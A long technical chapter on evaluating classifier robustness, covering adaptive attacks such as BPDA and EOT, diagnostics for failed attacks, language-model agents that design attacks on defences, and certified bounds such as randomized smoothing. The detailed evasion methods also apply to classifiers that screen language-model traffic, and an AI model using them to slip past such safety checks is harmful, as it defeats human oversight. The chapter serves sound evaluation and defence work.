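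Future attacks may go beyond those on record, however. An attacker who can get a phishing page through by cropping a logo has no reason to do anything harder, but she may have one if the detector's owner blocks cropped logos. The record also covers only the attacks that someone noticed. Xu and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need gradients to run a powerful search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly assumes that an attacker who avoids gradients would follow much the same strategy as the paper's gradient-based attack, but pick candidate changes at random and keep the best.

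Attackers' access also varies between products. A bank can hide its fraud detector behind a payment system, but a company that installs a classifier on its customers' computers gives it to any attacker who becomes a customer. The attacker can then study the program directly and run unlimited tests without anyone noticing. For such a product, the lack of known gradient attacks is a poor reason to leave them out of the evaluation.

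Evaluators therefore need to test the classifier against both the simple tricks that attackers already use and the strongest automated search that produces working objects. They should run the simple tricks through the complete system, including the software that reads the files. The search can sensibly start with a feature-space attack if its constraints allow everything a real attacker could do. When that attack finds a vector that evades the detector, the evaluator still has to build the corresponding object, run it to check that it works, and submit it to the detector.

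An evaluation should report how many objects the attack broke. Suppose an attack starts from 200 malicious files, 50 of them stop working, and 120 of the other 150 get past the detector. The detector missed 80% of the working files, which is the figure its designer needs. The attacker succeeded with 60% of the files she started from, which better measures how useful the attack is to her with her current tools. If better software broke fewer files, and the additional working files were equally hard to detect, the first figure would stay at 80% and the second would rise towards it.

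## Telling a robust classifier from a failed attack

In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov's strongest attack got only 0.025% of malicious samples past their nonlinear PDF detector, and they thought the detector was robust. Four years later, Tong and colleagues got 84% of malicious samples past the same detector by searching among real files, which showed that the 2013 attack had been weak.

A failed attack does not by itself show that a classifier is robust, because the search may have missed an adversarial example. A successful attack does prove that the classifier is weak, since it produces an adversarial example that anyone can check. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while its designer must show that no attack can succeed. A mathematical proof can show this for some classifiers.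 For the rest, the evaluator has to attack as hard as she can and look for signs that the attack itself went wrong.

### Gradient masking and its remedies

Attacks often fail because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients do not help an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. The flat score of the neural network in the 2013 PDF experiment is an early example. An attacker who encounters a flat loss needs a different loss, such as the one Biggio and colleagues created by adding the density term.

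Athalye and colleagues describe three other forms, which they call obfuscated gradients because the defence's design makes the gradients useless. Some designers do this on purpose and others by accident.

Shattered gradients occur when part of the classifier changes in jumps, or when rounding errors in the computation destroy the slopes. Suppose a designer protects the two-feature detector g(x) = x₁² + 2x₂ − 0.5 by rounding both features to the nearest tenth before computing g. A tiny change to the sample (1, 0.5) does not alter the rounded values, so both slopes are 0 and PGD never moves the sample. The attacker can overcome this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). She computes the score with the rounding in place, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the features unchanged. The gradient at (1, 0.5) is then (2, 2), as it was without the defence. With steps of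 0.3 and a limit of 0.5, she again reaches (0.5, 0) in two steps, where g is −0.25 and the sample evades the detector.

BPDA needs a smooth substitute that behaves much like the real function. If the defence is a filter that removes noise from images, the substitute can return the image unchanged, because the filtered image looks much like the original. The substitution makes each gradient slightly wrong, so the attack usually takes more steps.

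Random gradients occur when a defence changes the input or the network at random for every query. Each gradient then describes only one draw, so an attacker should average the gradient over many draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the slope for some pixel is +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in the rest, a single draw gives the wrong sign 40% of the time, while the average of 100 draws gives it only about 2% of the time. One defence resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers considered an attack on all the possible sizes and positions computationally impossible, and reported 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% with EOT.

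Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs an image through the same computation many times, for example to clean it before classifying it. The gradient is then a product with one factor for each pass. If every factor is 0.5, fifty passes shrink the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁵, and if every factor is 2, they increase it to about 10¹⁵. The attacker can avoid the repeated passes by searching only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged. She writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function that produces only such images, and follows the gradient with respect to z. BPDA can work here too. It reduced the robust accuracy of one cleaning defence from a claimed 46% to 9%.

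### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Using attacks that kept to each paper's threat model, Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven, and to 55% for the seventh. They could not disprove the claims for the remaining two defences, which both used adversarial training.

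One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers wanted to break the largely linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Because gradient descent does not work directly on ones and zeros, they built a special attack, used it for adversarial training, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ strength of 0.031, about 8/255.

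Their own results suggested that their white-box attack was too weak. Adversarial examples transferred from another network had brought accuracy down to 67%, and a white-box attacker could have used those same examples. When Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient with smooth ramps in place of the encoding's jumps, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker, because the network had learned to resist a weak attack and this gave it little protection against a stronger one.

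### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one the evaluator designs after the defence is complete, using everything she knows about it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers tested their defences this way in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them, even though most of the defences came with an adaptive evaluation.

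They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give the failure rate among all published defences. But they report every case they selected, whatever the outcome, and the designers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed that the attacks worked.

One of these defences is based on error-correcting codes. It gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a string of ones and zeros and trains a separate network to predict each digit. The classifier then picks the class whose string is closest to the predictions, so a few wrong digits should not change the result. The designers reported 57% robust accuracy at an attack strength of 0.031.

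Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the designers also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a strength of 0.5. At that strength an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey one, since no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from the middle of its range. A deterministic classifier gives identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy on them is at most 10%, and an attack that leaves it at 40% must have failed. The designers had concluded from the same graph that the attack was working, because accuracy fell quickly as the strength rose.

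The cause was in the program, which squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1 and took its logarithm before the cross-entropy loss took another. Rounding errors in these steps ruined the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the margin, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, started each attack from five random points, and kept any adversarial example found along the way, even if later steps lost it. These changes brought accuracy below 5%.

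None of this needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often reused an adaptive attack written for another defence, or combined so many goals in one loss (one evaluation added up four terms) that the search could not optimise them all. They recommend keeping attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack fails.

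A loss can also rise without bringing the attacker closer to success. Another of the thirteen defences has one detector for each class and chooses the class with the highest detector score. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. A change to the input that adds 4 to both scores raises the wrong class to 7, but the classifier still chooses the correct class, which now scores 9. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the score of one wrong class at a time relative to all the others. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37% at a false positive rate of 5%.

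They warn designers against using these attacks as templates. For any attack, they argue, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, so a defence that survives earlier attacks has passed only a sanity check. For classifiers that screen language-model traffic, too, a record of blocking known attacks is little evidence of how well a classifier would withstand attacks designed for it.

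### Checks on the results

An evaluator can catch many broken attacks from the accuracy figures alone. Athalye and colleagues proposed the checks below, except the one on the number of steps, which Tramèr and colleagues used repeatedly.

1. Remove the limit on the size of the change. Accuracy must fall to 0%, because the attacker may now replace the image with a picture of something else. It should also fall steadily as the limit rises. The sign of trouble is a curve that levels off above zero. The test of LLaVA, which still answered half the questions correctly when the attacker could replace the whole photograph, fails this check.
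2. Run more steps. If the attack keeps the best point it has found, extra steps cannot hurt, and after a while they should stop helping. It is a bad sign if accuracy goes up with more steps, or if it is still falling when the run ends.
3. Compare PGD with a single-step attack such as FGSM. If the single step leaves a lower accuracy, PGD is getting stuck.
4. Compare white-box with black-box attacks. A transfer or query attack that does better than the white-box one points to masked gradients.
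5. Try random changes within the limit, 100,000 or more per image. They should not find adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.

The second check would have exposed a defence that trained several networks to disagree in their wrong answers. Its designers reported 48% robust accuracy at a strength of 0.01, after attacks of only 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Repeating the attack from three random starts lowered it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after a few repetitions.

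A check can show that something is wrong without identifying the cause. On another of the thirteen defences, trying a few thousand random changes to each image reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to below 50%. But this classifier was itself random and mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could have submitted the same image repeatedly until the classifier mislabelled it by chance.

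Passing all the checks does not prove that the gradients are sound. Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. The paper examines defences that add random noise inside the network, and argues that one cannot tell from the signs whether such a defence relies on obfuscated gradients.

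An evaluator has to stop looking for stronger attacks at some point. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 37% accuracy on the defence with one detector per class, and they think the true figure is not much lower. Nothing in the defence seems likely to mask gradients, and their attack is simple enough that programming errors are unlikely. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They acknowledge that without a proof, this remains an empirical judgement.

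### Indicators of a failed attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) examines an attack as it runs on each image, because the accuracy figures do not show which part of the attack is at fault. It uses six measurements, each corresponding to a particular fault.

| What to examine | Sign of trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the original image | It is zero, or the program returns an error | BPDA |
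| Loss at 100 random points very close to the image | On average it differs from the original loss by 10% or more | EOT |
| Every point the attack has visited | An earlier point fools the classifier, but the last one does not | Return the best point |
| Lowest attack loss so far | The last 10 steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement | More or larger steps |
| Results on a simplified copy and on the real classifier | The attack fools only the copy | Attack the whole defence |
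| The attack without a limit | It fails | A different loss |

The evaluator examines the gradient and the nearby losses on about ten images before she runs the attack, because a fault there would waste the full run. After the run, she checks the visited points, the progress of the loss and any simplified copy, makes the repairs, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails with no sign of trouble, she removes the limit for about ten images. Software can take all six measurements, but the last two repairs in the table are hard to automate because someone has to understand the defence first.

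Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe the third fault. In the four most popular Python attack libraries, PGD returned the last point on its path even if that point no longer fooled the classifier.

They tested the method on seven defences, using 100 test images for each. Earlier work had already shown that most of the original evaluations were wrong, so the experiment checks whether the indicators would have caught known errors.

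| Defence | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (makes the network extremely confident) | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (keeps only the largest values in each layer) | 67% | 9% |
| Random transformations of the image | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity (the networks trained to disagree) | 48% | 0% |
| "Weakness into a strength" (rejects suspicious images) | 77% | 1% |
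| JPEG compression before classification | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (adds a class for adversarial examples) | 75% | 3% |

Every original attack in the table triggered at least one indicator. Two sound evaluations that Pintor and colleagues included for comparison, of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, triggered none. Automatic attacks were not always a substitute for these checks. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, for example, left the "weakness into a strength" defence with an accuracy of 68%.

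Two of the indicators still flagged the repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All, which suggests that the remaining 9% accuracy under attack was not real either. This defence makes the network's output jump after tiny changes to the input, so each gradient is valid only in a very small region. Pintor and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points around the image. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 points and reduced the accuracy of two networks with the same defence to 0% and 0.16%.

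The indicator based on attacks without a limit also flagged six published networks with a reputation for robustness. On each network, Auto-PGD failed for at least 2 of the 10 images tested. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the published evaluations are unreliable. This goes somewhat further than the evidence, because a search that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within 8/255, the limit at which those papers measured accuracy. There is much stronger reason to doubt the evaluation of one of the six networks, on which the attack failed for all 10 images and the measured accuracy was 90%.

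Pintor and colleagues do not treat the absence of warnings as evidence of robustness. They compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of fault but cannot guarantee that no other faults remain.

### A table that hides a broken attack

Suppose a designer reports that an image classifier with ten equally common classes has 61% robust accuracy against 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. The full results below are all invented.

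| Attack | Strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 47% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 62% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 61% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 16/255 | 57% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 128/255 | 31% |
| Transfer from another network | 8/255 | 70% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 8/255 | 39% |
| Best of 100,000 random changes | 8/255 | 88% |

Much of the table looks as expected for a working attack. Accuracy falls as the strength rises, and neither the transfer attack nor random changes do better than PGD. The results for 10 and 100 steps are almost the same, which would normally suggest that the search had finished.

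But FGSM leaves only 47%, so PGD is doing worse than a single-step attack. Square Attack leaves 39% without using any gradients. At 128/255 the attacker can turn every image grey, so the true accuracy is at most 10%, yet the table shows 31%. The designer can already conclude that robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 39%. It may well be lower, because FGSM and Square Attack may fail on different images.

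The indicators rule out shattered and random gradients, because the gradient exists for every image and the loss barely changes at nearby points. PGD also never finds an adversarial example and then loses it. On most of the surviving images, however, the last 10 of the 100 steps account for about a tenth of the total improvement in the loss, so the search is still progressing slowly and steadily and is far from finished.

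The designer then checks the step itself and finds that the program multiplies the step size by the raw gradient instead of by its sign. Where the network is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy is tiny, so the image hardly moves, and ten times as many steps make no visible difference. FGSM did better because its code took the sign. After the designer corrects the error, PGD reduces accuracy to 3%.

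Tramèr and colleagues found a missing sign in the PGD code for the "weakness into a strength" defence. They noticed it because PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and over 32% with another, although the two losses usually give similar results. The defence used the same faulty PGD to judge whether an image was suspicious, so the error probably weakened the defence as well as the test.

### Dummy classes

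Even an attack with good gradients and enough steps can fail if it optimises the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a recent kind of defence that pairs every real class with a dummy class. During training, the network learns to assign ordinary images to the real class and adversarial ones to its dummy. In use, the classifier maps each dummy class back to its real class, so an image labelled "dummy cat" comes out as "cat".

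Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until the scores are 1 for "cat", 2 for "dog", 4 for "dummy cat" and 0 for "dummy dog". A standard attack counts this as a success because "cat" no longer has the highest score. But the classifier still outputs "cat", because it treats "dummy cat" as "cat". To fool it, the attacker has to get the score for "dog" or "dummy dog" above those for both "cat" and "dummy cat".

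DAWA therefore lowers the scores of the correct class and its dummy partner together, with more weight on whichever is higher. On a CIFAR-10 network with this defence, accuracy at 8/255 was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under DAWA. On two other networks, it was 57.18% under AutoAttack and 31.32% under DAWA, and 50.18% and 39.83% respectively. DAWA did almost as well with only 100 steps, compared with AutoAttack's 4,900, so its advantage came from its objective rather than from more steps.

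All the networks came from the paper that introduced the defence, and DAWA's figures are only upper limits on the true robust accuracy, but the result still shows a gap in the usual checks. Every attack in AutoAttack, including Square Attack, tries to make another class score higher than the correct one, so comparing white-box and black-box results might not reveal the error. An evaluator can guard against it by working out exactly when the finished system gives a wrong answer and building the loss from that condition. Tramèr and colleagues had said that no automatic tool could supply this kind of adaptation.

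### The path of an attack

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) tested whether the way an attack progresses can show how robust a classifier is. The study used three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One had ordinary training, and two had adversarial training at ℓ∞ strengths of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule recorded the loss and the gradient at each of PGD's 20 steps for 3,000 images per network.

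| Network | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training at 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial training at 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The loss rose similarly for the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.39 for one and 0.44 for the other, although their accuracies at an attack strength of 0.2 differ by 60 points. The curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks are almost equally robust, so similar curves are expected. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish strong networks from weak ones, but the comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that a curve recorded at one attack strength does not predict accuracy at a larger one.

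At the start of the attack, successive gradients pointed in similar directions for the network trained at 0.1, with an average cosine of 0.76. For the network trained at 0.2, the average was only 0.20. Such erratic gradients might suggest masking, but this network was at least as robust as the other at both strengths. Masking remains possible, because Durgule used only PGD.

The number of steps before an image's label changes separated the networks best. This is partly true by definition, since an image that keeps its label through all 20 steps also counts towards robust accuracy for that run. Durgule recommends using such measurements alongside robust accuracy. The study covers one small architecture and one data set, so other networks may behave differently.

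### Adaptive attacks by language models

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert who reads the defence's paper and code, guesses where it is weak, and tests the guess. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models can do this on their own, both against defences from real research and against simplified ones that resemble homework exercises. Their agent, a program that lets a language model carry out the attack, broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences. A stronger language model broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%), so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on the real defences.

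These scores date from March 2025 and are weak evidence of what current models can do. Even an agent at that level could be useful for a low-effort first attempt, because an evaluator can check any adversarial example it finds by running the classifier. The real defences that withstood the agents should not be considered more secure as a result, for the same reason that the PDF detector should not have been in 2013.

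## Proving that no attack within a bound can succeed

When an attack fails, a different attack might still succeed. For some classifiers, the evaluator can rule this out by proving that no change within the stated attack strength alters the label. Such a proof covers every attack within that strength, including those that nobody has invented yet.

### Why trying every change doesn't work

The quantity the evaluator wants is the loss under attack, the worst loss that any permitted changes to the test set could cause. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, write it as

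Lᴬ(h, D) = max L(h, D′), over all D′ in A(D).

Here h is the classifier, D is the test set, and A(D) contains every version of D the attacker could produce. If L is the error rate and the attacker may alter every input, the loss under attack is 1 minus the true robust accuracy.

The evaluator can try every permitted change only when there are few of them. If the attacker can switch K features on or off, each input has 2^K versions. With 30 such features and 1,000 test inputs, there are about a trillion versions, which would take 12 days to check at a million per second. With 60 features, it would take more than 30 million years. If a pixel can take any value in a range, the input has infinitely many versions, so a proof has to deal with whole sets of inputs at once.

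### Attacks and proofs bound the answer from opposite sides

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might fool the classifier on more inputs. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and provably continues to label correctly under any attack within the bound. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because the classifier may also be secure on inputs for which no proof was found.

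Suppose a model has 62% accuracy under attack and 48% certified accuracy on 1,000 images. It misclassifies 380 images under attack, including those it already got wrong without the attack, and 480 images are proven robust. The other 140 are undecided, so true robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is between 48% and 62%. A better attack could lower the upper bound, and a better proof method could raise the lower bound. If an attack breaks an image that the evaluator has certified for the same threat model, either the attack program or the certification program has a bug.

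### The exact answer for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the evaluator can compute the exact limit by hand. A change δ alters g by at most the length of the weight vector w times the length of δ. So g can't reach 0 until the ℓ2 size of the change is

|g(x)| / ‖w‖.

An attacker who moves directly against the weights reaches 0 at exactly this distance, so no proof could guarantee more.

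The four-word spam filter, whose weight vector has length 3.2, gave the advertisement for discount pills a score of 2.5. The message is therefore 2.5/3.2 = 0.78 from the decision boundary, and the filter still blocks it after any smaller ℓ2 change. For an ℓ1 limit, the evaluator divides by the largest absolute weight instead, which gives 2.5/2.0 = 1.25. Adding or disguising one word is a change of size 1, so it can't get this message through. Because the calculation lets features take any value, it covers every change the spammer could make, as well as many impossible ones.

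### Exact search and program analysis for trees

Decision trees have no useful gradient, but their yes-or-no questions suit an exact search. In 2016 Alex Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search for the smallest change to an input that evades a collection of trees as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each question in the trees becomes a variable that is 0 or 1. The constraints keep the answers consistent (a pixel can't be both below 0.2 and above 0.5), lead the input to one leaf in each tree, and require the sum of the leaves' values to give the wrong label. If the solver runs to completion, it finds the smallest such change or proves that none exists, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of questions.

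Calzavara and colleagues accept a less exact answer to avoid this growth. They also allow for attackers that no ℓp norm describes, by giving the attacker a budget and a list of changes that each use up a set amount of it. In an example adapted from theirs, a tree checks whether the second feature is at most 10. If it is, the tree checks whether the first feature is at most 5, and labels the input +1 if so and −1 if not. The attacker has a budget of 10. Lowering the first feature by up to 1 uses 5 of it, and raising the second by up to 1 uses 4.

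Starting from (8, 8), the attacker can make at most two changes, so the first feature stays at 6 or above and the second at 10 or below. The tree outputs −1 for every input within those limits. Starting from (6, 8), a single change lowers the first feature to 5 and flips the label.

TreeCert, a tool by Calzavara and colleagues, translates the decision tree and the attacker into a computer program, then analyzes that program without running it, as software engineers do to find bugs. It computes which leaves the altered input could reach. Its estimate may include inputs that the attacker can't produce, which causes false alarms, but it never misses an attack. The error rate it computes is therefore an upper bound on the loss under attack. Calzavara and colleagues compared this bound with the true value in cases small enough to check exhaustively.

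| Data set, at the largest budget compared | Error without attack | True loss under attack | TreeCert's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census: is a person's income above $50,000? | 14% | 20% | 21% |
| House: is the price at least the median? | 10% | 18% | 19% |
| Wine: is the quality score at least 6? | 24% | 38% | 40% |

For the Census tree, the exhaustive check took roughly three times as long with each increase of 20 in the budget, and needed more than 12 hours at a budget of 100. TreeCert always finished within an hour. The experiments covered only single trees, so they don't show how tight the bounds would be for a forest like PDFrate's.

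### Bounding a network layer by layer

Most units in the networks that researchers verify add up weighted inputs and apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Bound propagation starts with the range of each input and computes the range of each unit's output, one layer at a time, until it reaches the final score.

Suppose a malicious sample has two features, both equal to 1, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The network has two hidden units,

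h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and computes g = h₁ − 2h₂. Both features lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so:

- h₁ is between 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 and 1.1 + 1.1 − 1 = 1.2.
- x₁ − x₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.2.
- g is at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

The score stays above 0, so no attack of strength 0.1 can evade this network.

At a strength of 0.2, the same calculation only shows that g is at least 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, which doesn't rule out a successful attack. Yet no attack succeeds at this strength either. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.8, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 1.2. Plain intervals ignore such connections, and the error tends to build up from layer to layer.

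The evaluator can recover the proof by splitting the problem into two cases, because the score is positive in both. If x₁ is at most x₂, then h₂ is 0 and g is at least 0.6. If x₁ is greater than x₂, then g = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1, which is at least −1.2 + 2.4 − 1 = 0.2. With splitting, the proof works for every strength below 0.25, where attacks begin to succeed, while intervals alone stop working at about 0.17.

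Every ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so 50 such units give more than 10¹⁵. A verifier is called complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or an adversarial example. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Practical verifiers limit the splitting by using tighter bounds. The best known, α,β-CROWN, bounds each unit by linear expressions in the inputs instead of plain numbers, which preserves some of the connections that intervals lose. It splits cases only where these bounds are too loose.

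A much cheaper method bounds how far the whole network can stretch a change. If the scores never move more than L times as far as the input, L is a Lipschitz constant of the network, and the label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

With scores of 2.0 and 1.4 and L = 1, this distance is 0.42, and computing it takes a single run of the network. Multiplying the constants of an ordinary network's layers gives a valid L, but the product is usually far too large to be useful. For example, ten layers that each at most double a change give L = 1,024, which reduces the distance to 0.0004. Designers therefore build layers that can't stretch a change and train the network to keep its scores well apart.

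### Randomized smoothing

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published the standard form of randomized smoothing in 2019. It doesn't need to analyse the network's layers. It builds a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common label. If the original network gives that label with probability p, which must be above one half, no ℓ2 change smaller than

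σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. When an attacker moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by a distance r, the share of votes for the original label falls the most if the network's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. Even then, the share only falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, moving the centre by 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to about 75%, and it doesn't fall to 50% until r reaches 0.64.

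The evaluator can only estimate p from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", she can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.87, which reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. At that confidence level, on average up to 10 of 10,000 certificates could be wrong. More copies allow a larger radius, but each copy requires another run of the network.

Sampling also limits the radius that the evaluator can certify. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, she can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.9993, so with σ = 0.25 she can't certify a radius above 0.80. Such a limit probably explains the sudden drops to zero in certified accuracy that *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports for ordinary smoothing on MNIST.

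| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.6% | 69.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 97.4% | 94.6% | 90.2% | 82.6% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 23.8% | 0% |

### Certified accuracy and network size by 2026

Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run them on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first among thirteen tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Its developers, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, say in *Clip-and-Verify* that it also won every year from 2021 to 2025.

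The runner-up, vibecheck, was a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University had built in two months with an AI coding assistant. It finished ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, which had come second and third in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network was an image classifier, and in some of its problems the attacker could change only one pixel. The two image transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters and only two or three layers, because transformers are hard to verify. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

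Certified accuracy depends heavily on the training method. The first three rows below come from networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to certify and then checked with α,β-CROWN. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data | Permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
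| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz network | ℓ2, 108/255 | 71.6% | 49.0% |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results aren't comparable, because an ℓ2 limit of 108/255 lets the attacker change a single colour value by 108 levels. The last row shows AOL, an older network with 136 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz networks to around a billion parameters and reports better results than earlier designs on almost every measure, but not on the one in that row.

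These guarantees reduce accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, Kaulen's network classifies 57.19% of them correctly. One of the networks that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 still classified 59.53% of images correctly under AutoAttack at about the same strength. That figure is only an upper bound on that network's true robust accuracy, but a designer who insists on a proof would be choosing a network that is less accurate when there is no attacker.

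Verification also takes a lot of computing time. Kaulen allowed 1,000 seconds per image, and the 2,994 of 60,000 checks that ran out of time used about 35 days in total. Unfinished checks can make a comparison inconclusive. At 2/255, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of its checks unfinished, while a wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% unfinished. If α,β-CROWN settled all the other images, true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the ordinary network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, so either could be more robust.

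Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks because it only has to run them. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images, before an existing classifier labelled it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same arrangement and reports that the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs is 88.6%. It also finds that extra cleaning steps add more randomness, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

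### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes within its bound, which can be very small. An ℓ2 change of 0.64 spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour image alters each of its 150,528 values by less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can have an ℓ2 size of about 12, so a smoothing certificate of 0.64 gives no assurance against it. The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who shifts the picture sideways or submits a different one.

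A proof can also be correct for a threat model that doesn't match the real attacker. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways, turned every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the resulting points. A verifier can prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box. But a rewording the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box, and most points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

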